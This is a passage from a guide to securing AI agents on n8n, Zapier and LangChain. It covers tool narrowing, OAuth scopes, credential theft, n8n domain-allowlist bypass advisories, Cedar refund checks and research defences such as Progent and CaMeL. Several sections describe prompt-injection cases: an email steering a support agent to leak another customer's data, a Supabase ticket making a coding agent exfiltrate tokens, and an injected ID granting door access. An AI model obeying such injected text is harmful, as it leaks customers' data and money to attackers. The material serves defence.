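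The measures so far depend on each builder's care, but an administrator can also make some tools unavailable to all builders. On a self-hosted n8n instance, the `NODES_EXCLUDE` setting lists the nodes that nobody can use. According to n8n's *v2.0 Breaking changes*, this list has contained two nodes by default since version 2.0: Execute Command, which runs shell commands, and Local File Trigger, which starts a workflow when a file changes.

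An administrator's own value replaces the default list, so setting it to `[]` enables every node, and setting it only to block HTTP Request accidentally re-enables Execute Command. The same can happen on an instance that already had its own list before the upgrade to 2.0. To block web requests on 2.x, an administrator also has to list the legacy HTTP Request Tool, which is a separate node.

The setting covers the whole instance, including fixed workflows where no model chooses anything. A company that needs HTTP Request for those workflows could run its agents on a separate instance with a stricter list. Starting with version 3.0, n8n will no longer load unverified community nodes, which outside developers publish, unless the administrator allows them.

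Zapier offers controls on tool access mainly in its Enterprise plan, where administrators can restrict which apps and actions people in the account use. According to Zapier, they can also allow or block web requests made by an agent's code actions, either for the whole account or for single apps. Beta tools that let an agent build new workflows stay off in Enterprise accounts until an owner or super admin opts in. This default is useful because a workflow created by a manipulated agent could keep running after the conversation ends.

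### The support agent with narrower tools

The builder can now cut the support agent from six tools to five. The HTTP tool goes, and a search of the shop's own help articles replaces web fetching. Before the agent starts, the workflow finds the customer who belongs to the email's verified sender address and uses that customer in both look-ups. The inputs then divide as follows:

| Tool | The model fills in | The builder or workflow fixes |
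|---|---|---|
| Search help articles | Search words | Which articles it searches |
| Look up the customer record | Nothing | The customer and the fields returned |
| Look up orders | Nothing | The customer and the fields returned |
| Send a reply | The text | The recipient, with no copies to anyone else |
| Issue a refund | The order and the amount | The customer whose orders are eligible |

The article search must leave out any comments that customers post under the articles. It then returns only text that staff can write, so it is not a way in. The search words stay inside the shop's systems, so it is not a way out either. That leaves one way in (the email), two sources of private data and one way out (the reply), which reduces the number of theft paths from 18 to 1 × 2 × 1 = 2.

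Both remaining paths lead back to the person who wrote in. Suppose an attacker emails the shop from his own address and fully controls what the model does next. The look-ups return only his own record and orders, because the workflow chose the customer before the model read the email. The reply goes to him. If he isn't a customer, the look-ups return nothing.

This depends heavily on fixing the customer, which the number of paths doesn't show. If the builder had fixed only the recipient, there would still be 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 paths, but the model could look up any customer. The attacker's email would make it fetch another customer's address, and the software would follow the rule and send the reply to the ticket's sender, who is the attacker. A fixed recipient protects against a third party, such as the author of a web page, but not against the ticket's sender, and anyone can write to a support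 address.

If the workflow restricts look-ups to one customer but lets the model choose the recipient, an attacker could forge a customer's address to retrieve her data, then have the model send it to his own address. Fixing the recipient as well ensures that the reply goes to the real customer.

This only works if the workflow identifies the sender correctly. Anyone can type a false address into an email's "From" line, so the shop's mail system should check that the sender's domain authorized the message. The reply must go to the checked address and not to the "Reply-To" line, which the sender can set to anything. These checks can't detect an attacker who has taken over a customer's mailbox, and who would still receive that customer's data. In version 3.0, n8n's Gmail Trigger collects up to ten emails per poll by default, so the workflow must keep each one tied to its own customer.

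A customer's own data can include things the customer shouldn't see, such as a staff note about suspected fraud, so the look-ups should return only fields that the shop would be willing to show her. The reply should go out as plain text, without images, because the customer may have unknowingly forwarded a message containing someone else's injection, and images in the reply could then leak data when she opens it.

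Delivery notes in the order record would again add an entry point and raise the number of paths to 2 × 2 × 1 = 4, but the extra paths would end at the same customer.

Refund paths fall from three to one, or to two with the delivery notes. The refund tool now accepts only the sender's own orders, so an email can't trigger a refund on somebody else's. It can still cause the model to refund a teapot that arrived in perfect condition, or to refund too much. Deciding whether a particular refund is justified requires a rule applied to each call or a person who looks at the claim, because narrowing the tool further would not settle that question.

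## Limiting the credentials behind the tools

The support agent's narrow tools may still log in with the original credentials, such as the database login that can change every row. A manipulated agent can't use that extra access as long as its tools work as intended, but a thief who copies the login from the server can. Narrowing the credential's own permissions limits what a thief can do with it.

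Auth0's *Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks and How to Fix Them* makes the same distinction. An agent may have only a calendar tool, but if that tool logs in with the user's full Google token, the token still gives access to the rest of the user's account. A narrow scope also limits the damage if a bug in a tool allows SQL injection.

### Keys, tokens and consent

An API key is a long string that a service accepts from any program that presents it. It usually works until someone revokes it. Some services let customers restrict a key to certain operations, while others issue only keys that can do everything the account can. A service account belongs to a program instead of a person, so the shop can narrow the account's permissions without affecting any employee, and the account keeps working when an employee leaves.

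OAuth is a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to her account without sharing her password. The program sends her to the service, for instance Google, with a list of the scopes it is requesting. Google shows her the list on a consent screen. If she agrees, Google sends the program a one-time code, which the program exchanges for an access token. The token typically expires after about an hour, and the program attaches it to each request.

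An agent that answers email at night can't ask anyone to log in again. Its platform therefore requests "offline" access, and Google issues a refresh token along with the access token, as Google's *How to handle granular permissions* notes. The platform uses the refresh token to get new access tokens, often for months, so the refresh token is more valuable to a thief than an access token. To use it, the thief also needs the ID and secret that identify the program to Google. On a self-hosted n8n instance, the builder enters both in the same credential that stores the refresh token, so a thief who can decrypt that credential gets all three.

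Changing the scopes in a credential's settings doesn't narrow an existing connection. The user approved its scopes when connecting the account, and n8n points out in its upgrade notes for one connector that refreshing a token doesn't send scopes. The builder should revoke the old access at the service and reconnect the account.

### What thieves did with Drift's tokens

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to take data from hundreds of companies. The tokens came from Drift, a website chat product owned by Salesloft. Drift's customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept sales records and support cases. Google's threat intelligence team reported that the attackers exported large amounts of data from Salesforce between 8 and 18 August and searched it for passwords and cloud access keys. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Google later found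 that the attackers had also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a small number of Google Workspace accounts.

The attackers didn't have to manipulate a chatbot, so limits on Drift's chat tools would not have stopped them. Narrower permissions in Salesforce would have reduced what each token could export. The identity company Okta reported that an attempt to use a stolen token on its Salesforce account failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses.

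The theft also shows why attackers want support data. Customers paste passwords and keys into support requests, so a token that can read old cases may give an attacker access to other systems.

### What Gmail's scopes permit

Mail is a good example of how much scopes can differ. Google publishes a description of each Gmail scope, and the three most relevant to the support agent compare as follows:

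| Access | What a thief could do | What he could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Send only (`gmail.send`) | Write to anyone from the shop's address | Read any message, including the replies |
| Read only (`gmail.readonly`) | Read every message and the mailbox's settings | Send, change or delete messages |
| Full access | Read, send and permanently delete all mail | Change a few settings reserved for administrators |

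Stolen read-only access to a mailbox is often more harmful than stolen send-only access. The mailbox may hold years of customers' addresses and complaints. If the shop used its support address to register with other services, a thief could also request password resets from those services and read the links as they arrive. Google puts `gmail.readonly` in its "restricted" class, together with full access, and `gmail.send` in the less strict "sensitive" class.

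Google advises developers to request full Gmail access only if their program must delete mail immediately, bypassing the trash. The `gmail.modify` scope allows reading and sending but not that kind of deletion. Programs that connect through the older protocols IMAP, POP3 or SMTP need full access, according to Google's *Restricted Scopes*. A builder who chooses a generic mail connector instead of a Gmail one may therefore end up with a broader token.

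None of these scopes can restrict recipients, so a thief with the send-only token can write to anyone, even if the workflow fixes the recipient.

### Getting a narrow scope from the platform

A service may offer a narrow scope that the automation platform never requests. On n8n's cloud service, the builder can connect Gmail with a sign-in button. On a self-hosted instance, she first registers her own app with Google. The setup steps on n8n's *Google* page don't include a choice of scopes for either route.

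Users have complained about this on n8n's forum. In *How to set Gmail OAuth for ONLY READ?*, sondre wanted read-only access, but the connection failed unless the user granted everything n8n requested. Another member explained that the built-in Gmail credential adds `gmail.modify` and `gmail.compose`. In *How to Restrict OAuth Scopes for Gmail in n8n to Only gmail.send*, a user who needed Gmail only for sending found that Google had detected four wider scopes, including full access, and nobody in the thread posted a solution.

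n8n's current documentation also offers no easy way to get send-only access. *Google OAuth2 generic* describes a credential for which the builder enters the scopes manually. The page's list of supported Gmail scopes includes neither `gmail.send` nor `gmail.readonly`, and n8n warns that unsupported scopes won't work. The narrowest listed scope that lets an unattended workflow send mail is `gmail.compose`, which also gives access to drafts.

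The forum's workaround is to use n8n's generic OAuth2 credential and contact Gmail through an HTTP Request node. sondre objected that this means rebuilding every operation the Gmail node already provides. That is a fair complaint for someone managing a whole inbox, but the support agent only needs to send replies. The builder can make one workflow with a fixed Gmail address and a fixed operation, then give it to the agent as a tool that accepts only the reply text. She should test this setup before relying on it and check the scopes on Google's consent screen.

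Other platforms show that this is a design choice. Okta (2025) added a setting to its own automation product so customers can specify the Gmail scopes. Workato, another automation platform, requests permission to send mail and manage labels, and requests read access only if the customer turns it on.

On Zapier, the developer of each integration generally decides which scopes it requests. The customer sees them when she connects the account but can't specify her own. Google's consent screen may let her decline individual permissions, but actions that depend on them will then fail.

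If the platform requires broad access, the shop can connect an account that contains very little. For example, it could create a mailbox that only sends replies, and have customers' answers go to the main support address. A thief with full access to that mailbox would find the agent's sent mail, but not all of the shop's correspondence.

A connector's scopes can also grow. In version 2.45, n8n's Microsoft Teams Trigger began to request permission to read the members of teams, according to n8n's *Release notes*. On n8n's cloud service, connecting fails until the customer's Microsoft administrator approves the new permission. The administrator should read the request before approving it, even if the only aim is to fix a broken workflow.

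### Whose account the agent uses

An agent can use a shared account, the builder's own account, or the account of the person who started the run. Datadog, a monitoring platform that also runs automated workflows, offers all three. By default, a workflow runs as its owner, and anyone who can edit it can reach the same resources as the owner.

The builder's own account is the quickest to connect, but it gives the agent access to everything she can reach, and the connection can fail when she leaves the company. A workflow can also depend on a person's privileges in less obvious ways. In Elastic's search and security software, a scheduled workflow without a service account uses the privileges of whoever last saved it, according to Elastic's *Workflow authorization*. An administrator who corrects a typo could therefore give the workflow far more access than its author had.

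An assistant that serves employees is often best run with the account of the person who starts it. n8n supports this for OAuth credentials. Its *Create and edit credentials* page describes a fixed credential, the default, which is the same for every run, and an end-user credential, which depends on who runs the workflow. An administrator sets up the end-user credential as a template, and each user connects their own account to it. If two employees run a workflow that summarises Gmail messages, each gets a summary of their own inbox.

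n8n's *End-user credentials* adds that other people, including administrators, can't see the data that such a run retrieves from a user's account. But the feature requires an Enterprise plan and is still in preview, and n8n advises against relying on it in production.

This arrangement keeps employees out of one another's accounts, but the agent's access may still be broad. In Auth0's example, a finance executive asks an agent to check the day's meetings and gives it a token that also covers her email and documents. An attacker who injects an instruction could then reach all of these if the agent has suitable tools.

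LangChain builders can write code that obtains a narrower token for each user. In Auth0's method, the user agrees to specific scopes, and Auth0 stores the user's Google credentials. When the agent calls a LangChain tool, a wrapper around the tool supplies a token with those scopes. Auth0 sells this service, but builders can use the same approach without its product.

Even Auth0's example grants more access than it needs. The tool only lists upcoming events, but its scope, `calendar.events`, also permits changing them. The tool would work equally well with one of Google's read-only calendar scopes, and a stolen token then couldn't be used to change the calendar.

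The support agent can't use an end-user credential, because a customer who emails about a teapot has no account on the shop's n8n instance. Her email doesn't log her in either, even if the shop has verified the sender's address. n8n supports end-user credentials with several triggers, including web forms and chats that require an n8n login, but it lists no email trigger among them. Datadog likewise lets a workflow run as its initiator only when the trigger has an end user.

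The support agent therefore needs shared credentials with narrow scopes. These credentials can't distinguish between customers, so that job stays with the workflow.

### Letting colleagues use a credential without seeing it

Limiting credentials also means deciding which colleagues may use them. In n8n, the owner of a credential can share it with individual users or with a project, which is a group of workflows and credentials with its own members. According to n8n's *Share credentials securely*, sharing is available on all cloud plans, but self-hosted instances need a Business or Enterprise plan. Recipients can run and publish workflows with the credential, but can't see or edit its details.

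Sharing the payment key with a large project lets many people build workflows that issue refunds. The shop can avoid this by giving the support agent its own project, limited to the credentials it needs and the people who maintain it.

Since version 2.46.0, n8n also lets members of a team project use their personal credentials there without sharing them. According to n8n's *Changelog*, every run now acts as a particular person and can use only the credentials that person may use. A colleague without access to a credential can edit the workflow but can't run or publish it with that credential. This helps prevent someone from changing a workflow to misuse another person's account. Allowing personal credentials also makes it easier for a builder to leave a team's agent running on her own account, so a reviewer should check who owns each credential.

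Zapier similarly lets members of a Team or Enterprise account share an app connection with colleagues, who can use it in their own workflows without seeing the password or token. As in n8n, the connection has the same scope for everyone who uses it.

An n8n administrator on an Enterprise plan can also restrict whole types of credential, though this feature is in preview too. From version 3.4.1, runs that use a restricted type fail until the administrator allows it again. This could keep payment credentials out of an instance that doesn't need to handle money, but it can't distinguish a payment key with narrow permissions from one with broad permissions.

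### Restricting where a credential may go

Someone who can use a credential but not see it may still be able to steal it. If they can attach it to a web request and choose the address, they can send the secret to a server they control. n8n's "Allowed HTTP Request Domains" setting, available on many credentials for web services, is meant to prevent this.

The setting has three options. "All" lets an HTTP Request node send the credential to any address, "Specific Domains" allows only the domains you list, and "None" blocks the credential's use in that node. If the shop uses the payment provider's own n8n node for refunds, it can set the payment key to "None". The mail credential from the workaround above needs "Specific Domains", with only Gmail's API domain on the list.

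n8n points out that the setting has no effect when a credential is used in its service's own node. It also controls only the destination. A payment key sent to the correct provider can do anything its scope permits, and a request without the credential can still go anywhere.

Security advisories published in 2026 describe three ways to bypass the setting. The first, CVE-2026-25631, affected only credentials with wildcard patterns, which permit all subdomains of a domain. According to OSV's *GHSA-2xcx-75h9-vr9h* (2026), a flaw in the HTTP Request node's domain check could let a logged-in attacker send such credentials elsewhere. Users who could not yet upgrade could avoid the flaw by listing each domain in full.

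GitLab's *GHSA-3875-8gcx-7v46* (2026) describes a flaw that let any logged-in user with access to a credential make the n8n server send it to a host outside the list. The flaw didn't depend on wildcards. The advisory rates it critical, at 9.1 out of 10.

GitLab's *GHSA-64xh-79j6-r5v8* (2026) concerns several AI model nodes that let the user enter a service's address but ignored the domain list. A workflow editor with permission to use a shared credential but not view it could therefore send the secret to their own server, then use it directly with the service.

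| Advisory | Who could exploit it | Fixed in n8n version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-25631 | A logged-in user, if the credential had wildcard domains | 1.121.0 |
| GHSA-3875-8gcx-7v46 | A logged-in user with access to the credential | 2.20.0 |
| GHSA-64xh-79j6-r5v8 | A workflow editor with use-only access to a shared credential | 2.31.5 and 2.32.1 |

All three attacks required an account on the n8n instance, so the advisories don't describe a way for a stranger to steal credentials by writing to the support address. The risk comes from the attackers described earlier, a colleague or someone who has taken over a colleague's login. Upgrading closes these holes, but three bypasses in about six months are a good reason to treat the domain list as a backup and to ask what each credential would permit if it leaked.

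Companies on n8n's Enterprise plan can keep secrets in an outside vault, and n8n retrieves them when needed. Upgrading to version 3.0 can widen access to these secrets. Before 3.0, an administrator could use a setting to control whether project roles had access to them. Version 3.0 removed that setting and gives project editors and admins access in their projects by default. A colleague who edits only the wording of the agent's replies might therefore gain access to secrets he doesn't need.

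To prevent this, the administrator has to create custom roles before upgrading. n8n's upgrade notes still describe 3.0 as an early access release, but its changelog lists 3.4.4 as the current stable version, so many organizations will face this change soon or already have.

### The support agent's credentials

A database credential can undo limits set elsewhere. In 2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated this with Supabase, a hosted database service, and its MCP server. The company built a mock support system in which customers could write tickets. A developer's coding agent could access the same database through a role that bypassed the rules on which rows each user may see.

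In a demonstration with invented data, General Analysis submitted a ticket containing instructions for the agent. When the developer asked the agent to show the latest tickets, it read the instructions, fetched secret tokens from a separate table, and wrote them into the ticket's thread, where the attacker could read them.

A database role without access to the token table would have stopped the agent from reading the tokens. Supabase's server also had a read-only mode, which would have stopped the agent from writing them into the ticket. But with read-only access alone, the agent could still have loaded the tokens into its context, and another tool could then have sent them out. The builder therefore needs to restrict which tables a login can read as well as whether it can write.

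With these limits, the support agent's credentials look like this:

| Credential | What it permits | What a thief could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Customer database login | Reading the customer and order tables | Copy every customer's details and orders |
| Support mail token | Sending mail | Write to anyone from the shop's address |
| Payment key | Issuing refunds | Refund past payments until someone stops him |

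In the database row, the thief can still copy all the customer data in the two tables, although he can't change an order or open a table of staff passwords. The builder can reduce this exposure by permitting access only to the columns that the look-ups return.

She could also replace access to the tables with a stored function that takes one email address and returns that customer's record and orders. Someone who stole the login would then have to know or guess each customer's email address. If the database accepted connections only from the n8n server's network address, the stolen login wouldn't work from anywhere else, but someone who had broken into that server could still use it.

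With the mail token, the thief could send customers a convincing request to pay again or confirm their card details. The emails would pass the usual sender checks because they would come from the shop's account. He couldn't read replies in the shop's mailbox, but he wouldn't need to if the emails linked to his own site.

An attacker who can use the payment key can cost the shop a great deal of money, although he can't easily keep the money himself. He might place orders and refund them after delivery, or he might just want to hurt the shop. Not every payment provider offers a key that can only issue refunds. If the narrowest key can also charge cards, the shop can keep it in a small separate program that accepts only refund requests, so that n8n holds only a credential for that program.

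The table covers the agent's tools, but the workflow has other credentials. The trigger may need one that can read the support mailbox. Someone who steals all the credentials on the n8n server could then read the mail, which removes much of the benefit of a send-only token. The shop can avoid storing the mailbox credential in n8n if its mail system passes each new message to the workflow. The model provider's key also needs a spending limit, because a thief could use it to run requests at the shop's expense.

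Putting a credential behind a separate workflow limits what an agent can do with it, but doesn't necessarily protect it from theft. In n8n's example, an agent adds a note to a customer database through a workflow, without having write access itself. If the workflow's credential is stored on the same server as the agent, an attacker who breaks into that server can steal it.

### Short-lived tokens and the work they create

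Making credentials expire quickly also limits the damage if one is stolen. *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, recommends temporary credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes. It also suggests attaching a session policy to each one, which narrows its permissions to a single task. Limits that apply to every task belong on the account the agent runs under, because each session policy covers only one task.

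For the shop, a small service could issue a new database credential for each email, limited to one customer's record and valid for 15 minutes. A thief who copied it would get one customer's data instead of everyone's. This would be much safer than the login in the table, mostly because of the narrow scope. A script can copy a small shop's entire customer database in 15 minutes, so a broad credential remains dangerous even if it expires quickly.

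Expiry also does not stop a manipulated agent, which acts during the run while its token is valid, or an attacker who can keep requesting new tokens. The service that issues tokens needs powerful permissions of its own, so the shop has to protect it at least as carefully as it would have protected the original login.

Short lifetimes can also interrupt an agent that runs unattended. n8n warns that if the shop registers its Google app for external users and leaves it in testing mode, consent and tokens expire after seven days. Someone has to reconnect the account every week, or the agent stops sending replies. The expiry applies to unfinished apps and is a poor substitute for a narrow scope. If everyone who connects belongs to the shop's Google Workspace organisation, the builder can register the app as internal instead.

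n8n renews ordinary OAuth access tokens itself, but a temporary database login or payment token takes more work. Credential fields can contain expressions that n8n fills in during a run, so a workflow could fetch a new token and pass it to the next step. The token then becomes part of the workflow's data, however, and may end up in the saved record of the run, where a colleague could read it. The builder would need to prevent n8n from saving that data or have a program outside n8n handle the token.

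An agent's permissions can grow over time even if they were carefully limited at first. AWS warns against granting more permissions whenever an agent reports an access error, without first checking whether it should have needed that access. It recommends reviewing permissions every quarter and removing unused ones. These reviews also matter for short-lived credentials, because an overly broad issuing rule produces an overly broad token every time.

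A company that already runs its agents on AWS can use temporary credentials without building much itself. A small shop on n8n will usually gain more from first narrowing the permissions of its long-lived credentials, limiting which network addresses can use them, and making sure someone can revoke each one quickly. It can then add short-lived credentials where theft would still do the most damage, which for the support agent is the customer database.

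## Checking each tool call and asking a person to approve it

The support agent has to issue refunds, so its payment key also permits refunds it shouldn't make, such as one for a teapot that arrived intact. The builder chooses scopes and tools before any email arrives, and these can only rule out whole kinds of action. Whether the agent should refund 48 euros on order 1047 depends on who placed the order, what it cost, and whether a colleague has already refunded it.

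Agent frameworks mostly leave it to the builder to check the values in each tool call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain, its companion library LangGraph, the agent library LlamaIndex, and a toolkit that connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All of them limit which tools an agent can call, but none checked by default whether the values in a particular call were allowed. A framework may reject malformed input, but an attacker's account number would pass that check if it were correctly formatted. Builders can add their own check, and releases after this June 2026 audit may behave differently.

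The gap matters most to builders who pick a cheap model. Mellafe Zuvic also summarises a test of 27 models in which the injected text presented a forbidden action as part of the user's task. On average, cost-optimised models attempted the action 60.3% of the time and flagship models 18.9%, though both groups had high outliers.

### A refund call, step by step

A policy check runs after the model requests a tool and before the tool executes. If the model requests a refund of 4,800 cents on order 1047, the check takes only the amount and the order number from the model. It gets the verified sender from the workflow, and the order's owner, price, delivery status and earlier refunds from the shop's database.

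Ordinary code then applies a rule to these facts. In Cedar, a language for access rules that Amazon developed, the rule could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support",
  action == Action::"issueRefund",
  resource
) when {
  resource.customer == context.sender &&
  resource.delivered &&
  context.amountCents > 0 &&
  context.amountCents + resource.refundedCents <= resource.paidCents
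};
```

The support agent may refund an order if it belongs to the sender, it has arrived, and total refunds would not exceed what the customer paid. If the customer paid 4,800 cents and has received no refund, Cedar allows the agent to refund the full amount. If a colleague has already refunded the order, a second refund would bring the total to 9,600 cents, so Cedar denies the call.

Cedar also refuses any call that no rule permits. Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine with its own rule language, can do the same if the builder sets refusal as the default. Rittenhouse and Johnson's guidance names both engines as ways to apply default refusal at scale, according to Help Net Security. A small shop doesn't need either one, since a few workflow conditions do the same job. An engine becomes useful when several agents share rules that someone has to review.

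Small mistakes in such code can defeat the check. An early version of ScopeGate, a checker built by Mellafe Zuvic, refused a refund if the amount was greater than the ceiling. NaN ("not a number") got through because computers treat "NaN is greater than the ceiling" as false. Other developers could easily make the same mistake. The corrected version allows only finite numbers between zero and the ceiling, and it refuses the call if anything goes wrong during the check. It stopped all 48 hand-made bypass attempts and all 29 forbidden calls from a model that saw the reason for each refusal and adapted. This was a small test by the tool's own author.

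For some actions, ScopeGate also requires an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the payment provider recognise a repeated request. If the connection drops just after the provider has paid, the agent may try again, and the key ensures the customer gets the money only once. The workflow has to supply the key, because a manipulated model could invent a new one for every call.

Mellafe Zuvic's strictest requirement is that no part of the rules may come from a model's output, even indirectly. An allowlist that another model compiled from old emails would violate it, because an attacker could have written one of the emails.

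These conditions don't establish whether the teapot was cracked. A refund request can meet all of them even if the customer is lying about her own delivered order or uses her email to manipulate the model into refunding her.

### Capping the loss

The shop can accept some of these losses if it limits their size. Suppose the agent can refund at most 50 euros per order and issue at most three refunds a day on its own, and a person must approve anything beyond that. Without a person's approval, the shop can then lose at most 3 × 50 = 150 euros a day, or 4,500 euros in 30 days if every refund is improper and nobody notices. This limit holds even if an attacker fully controls the model, but not if a thief steals the payment key and contacts the provider directly.

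The 50-euro limit must apply to the total refunded on an order, or the agent could refund the same order three times. For the daily limit of three refunds, a rolling 24-hour window is safer than a calendar day, which would let an attacker take three refunds just before midnight and three just after, for a total of 300 euros in a few minutes. The workflow should also fix the currency.

The cap fails if the builder puts the rule in the system prompt and relies on the model to count refunds. Each email starts a new run with an empty context, so the model has no record of earlier refunds. A hundred emails could then produce a hundred refunds and cost 5,000 euros. Giving the agent a memory of earlier runs doesn't fix this, because the model may miscount or accept a false claim in an email that the last three refunds were cancelled. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone,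 Akidau and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that rules about event counts need a trustworthy, ordered history. For the shop, that means a database table that only the refund workflow can change.

Even a correct table can fail to enforce the refund limit when two emails arrive together. Each run reads that the agent has issued two refunds today and issues another, bringing the total to four. The workflow should check the count and reserve the next refund in a single database transaction before it contacts the payment provider. If the provider doesn't answer, the reservation should stay until someone confirms that no money moved.

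An attacker could still use up the three refunds every morning. Honest customers would then have to wait for a staff member to approve theirs, which is annoying but much cheaper than having no limit.

### Where to put the check

In n8n, the builder can put the check in the separate workflow that serves as the refund tool. Its first steps fetch the facts and apply the rule, and the payment node comes last. If the builder also attaches the payment node directly to the agent, the model could bypass the check.

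LangChain's middleware can wrap each tool call, inspect its inputs and return a refusal instead of running the tool. This covers every tool the program runs through that agent, including tools added later. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) packages its research system as this kind of middleware, so a builder can add it in a few lines.

A gateway is a separate program between the agent and its MCP servers. Several agents can share its rules, and a colleague who can edit a workflow can't remove them. The rules work only if the servers refuse calls that don't come through the gateway. Shi and colleagues, who also offer Progent as a gateway, point out that a gateway can't protect tools built into the agent.

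On Zapier, the builder can leave the refund action out of the agent's tool list and have the agent send each proposed refund to an ordinary workflow. A filter or code step in that workflow can stop the run unless the order and amount meet the builder's conditions.

Wherever the check runs, the builder has to decide whether to tell the agent why a call was refused. Progent returns the reason so that the model can try something else and finish the task. The gateway that Millstone and colleagues describe returns only an unexplained failure. Withholding the reason is better for the support agent, because the person who receives its replies may be probing the rules.

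### Letting the rules follow the task

A general assistant's permissions have to change with each request, because rules that allowed everything it might be asked to do would give little protection. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that clearing the agent's context before working out new permissions keeps untrusted text from influencing them, but the agent then loses its record of what it was doing.

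Researchers have proposed several ways around this.

**Progent** lets a model write the rules and uses ordinary software to control how they change. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its inputs, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first rules permit only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient. One of the recent messages then contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

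Progent applies these changes automatically only if the new rules allow no tool call that the old ones refused. It checks this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all hold at once. Narrowing the Slack recipient therefore takes effect automatically, but adding permission to send email needs approval, even if the injection has completely misled the model that proposed it.

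*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) works with OAuth scopes instead of individual inputs. The agent submits a plan of tool calls, and a solver finds the set of scopes that covers the plan with the lowest total weight, where a scope's weight is the number of operations it permits. The user can allow a new scope once, for the session or always, or refuse it.

Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately would not always give the best result, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorised through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy. Counting operations is a crude measure of danger, since reading an event and deleting one count equally, though developers can substitute their own weights. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) observes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the set with the lowest total weight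 is unique. If two sets tie, the choice between them may matter to the user.

If an email tells a mail-reading agent to delete messages, MiniScope would block the deletion because the user hasn't granted the scope required for it. Once the user has granted permission to send mail, MiniScope doesn't check who the recipients are.

**CaMeL** sets the plan before the agent reads any untrusted content. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model, which can't call tools, extracts details from emails and pages. A prompt injection can't add a step to the program, and software can trace which data flows into which call.

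But an injection can still supply a false value. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give her daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. Text appended to the message gave a different ID, and the agent gave the attacker access. Tracking where the ID came from might not have helped, because both IDs were in the same message.

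Ji and colleagues propose **SEAgent**, which uses mandatory access control, meaning that it enforces rules the programs under it cannot change. People label each tool in advance, for instance by whether its output is trustworthy and how sensitive its action is. During a run, SEAgent builds a graph of how information moves between users, agents, tools and databases, and its rules describe forbidden paths through that graph. One sample rule blocks any moderately or highly sensitive action that follows unfiltered text from an outside source. Because the graph includes messages between agents, SEAgent can also block an untrusted agent that asks a trusted one to unlock a door. SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches, so a forgotten rule can let through a call that Progent would have refused.

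| Design | What it checks | Where the limit comes from | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | The tool and inputs of each call | A model's reading of the request, plus any fixed rules | Harm through calls that the rules allow |
| MiniScope | Whether a call fits the granted scopes | A solver, then the user's approval | Harmful inputs within a granted scope |
| CaMeL | The order of calls and the flow of data | A plan made from the request alone | False values in data the plan relies on |
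| SEAgent | The path that led to the call | Labels and rules that people review | Wrong labels and missing rules |

None of these designs fits the support agent well. Progent, MiniScope and CaMeL all start from a trusted person's request, while the support agent's request is a stranger's email. If a model derived the rules from that email, an attacker who sent it would in effect be writing them. SEAgent avoids this, but its sample rule would block every refund if the builder labelled the email as unfiltered outside text. Another of its rules forbids sending email after a tool has returned highly sensitive personal data, which is most of what a support agent does. The shop is better off with rules its own builder wrote. Progent or CaMeL could work much better for an assistant used by the shop's employees.

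### What the designs achieve in tests

Researchers often compare such defences on AgentDojo, a 2024 test suite that gives an agent ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: a bank account, a Slack workspace, travel booking, and an office with email, calendars and files. The attack is text placed in the data that the agent's tools return. AgentDojo measures how often the attack succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task.

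Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% when GPT-4o ran the agent, and from 6.8% to 0.5% with Claude Sonnet 4. Shi and colleagues say that agents completed about as many tasks as before, although they plot these rates instead of listing them. They left out two attacks that steer the agent from one legitimate hotel to another, because a rule on tool calls can't distinguish between the hotels.

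Ji and colleagues report a fall from 39.14% to zero with SEAgent. That result depends on correct labels, which a model drafted and people checked beforehand. They measured usefulness on a different suite, API-Bank. There, the share of correct tool calls fell from 79.3% to 71.3% on tasks with two tools but rose slightly on tasks with fewer or more tools. SEAgent wrongly flagged 5.1% of the tasks that needed three or more tools.

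The other two designs, MiniScope and CaMeL, are harder to compare with these. Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests they generated for ten real services, and measured permissions, delay and user effort instead of attacks. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time. Shi and colleagues note that CaMeL requires changing the agent's internal structure and affects how well the agent completes tasks.

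GPT-4o is an old model, and AgentDojo's standard attacks are weaker than the adaptive ones that Google DeepMind has since used. A fixed rule blocks a call no matter how persuasive the injected text is, so the results for fixed rules should carry over to newer attacks. This is less certain for results that depend on a model writing sensible rules, although three attacks aimed at Progent's rule-writing model raised the attack success rate only marginally, even with every proposed change approved.

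A defence with a high block rate can also obstruct legitimate work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should also measure wrongly refused calls, delay and the burden on users. Millstone and colleagues come closest to this in their test of a gateway that uses Cedar rules. Across 3,621 trials with simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two business record systems, the rate at which agents exposed protected data or completed a forbidden action fell from 57.6% to 0.2%, but the share of requests they fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%.

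Much of that lost work was work the agents should not have done. The share of tasks completed both usefully and safely rose by about 22 percentage points. The authors work for Redpanda, and their prototype is based on its production system. The test doesn't cover that system's controls on writing data, so it is better evidence about limiting what an agent can read than about limiting actions such as refunds.

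### Who writes the rules

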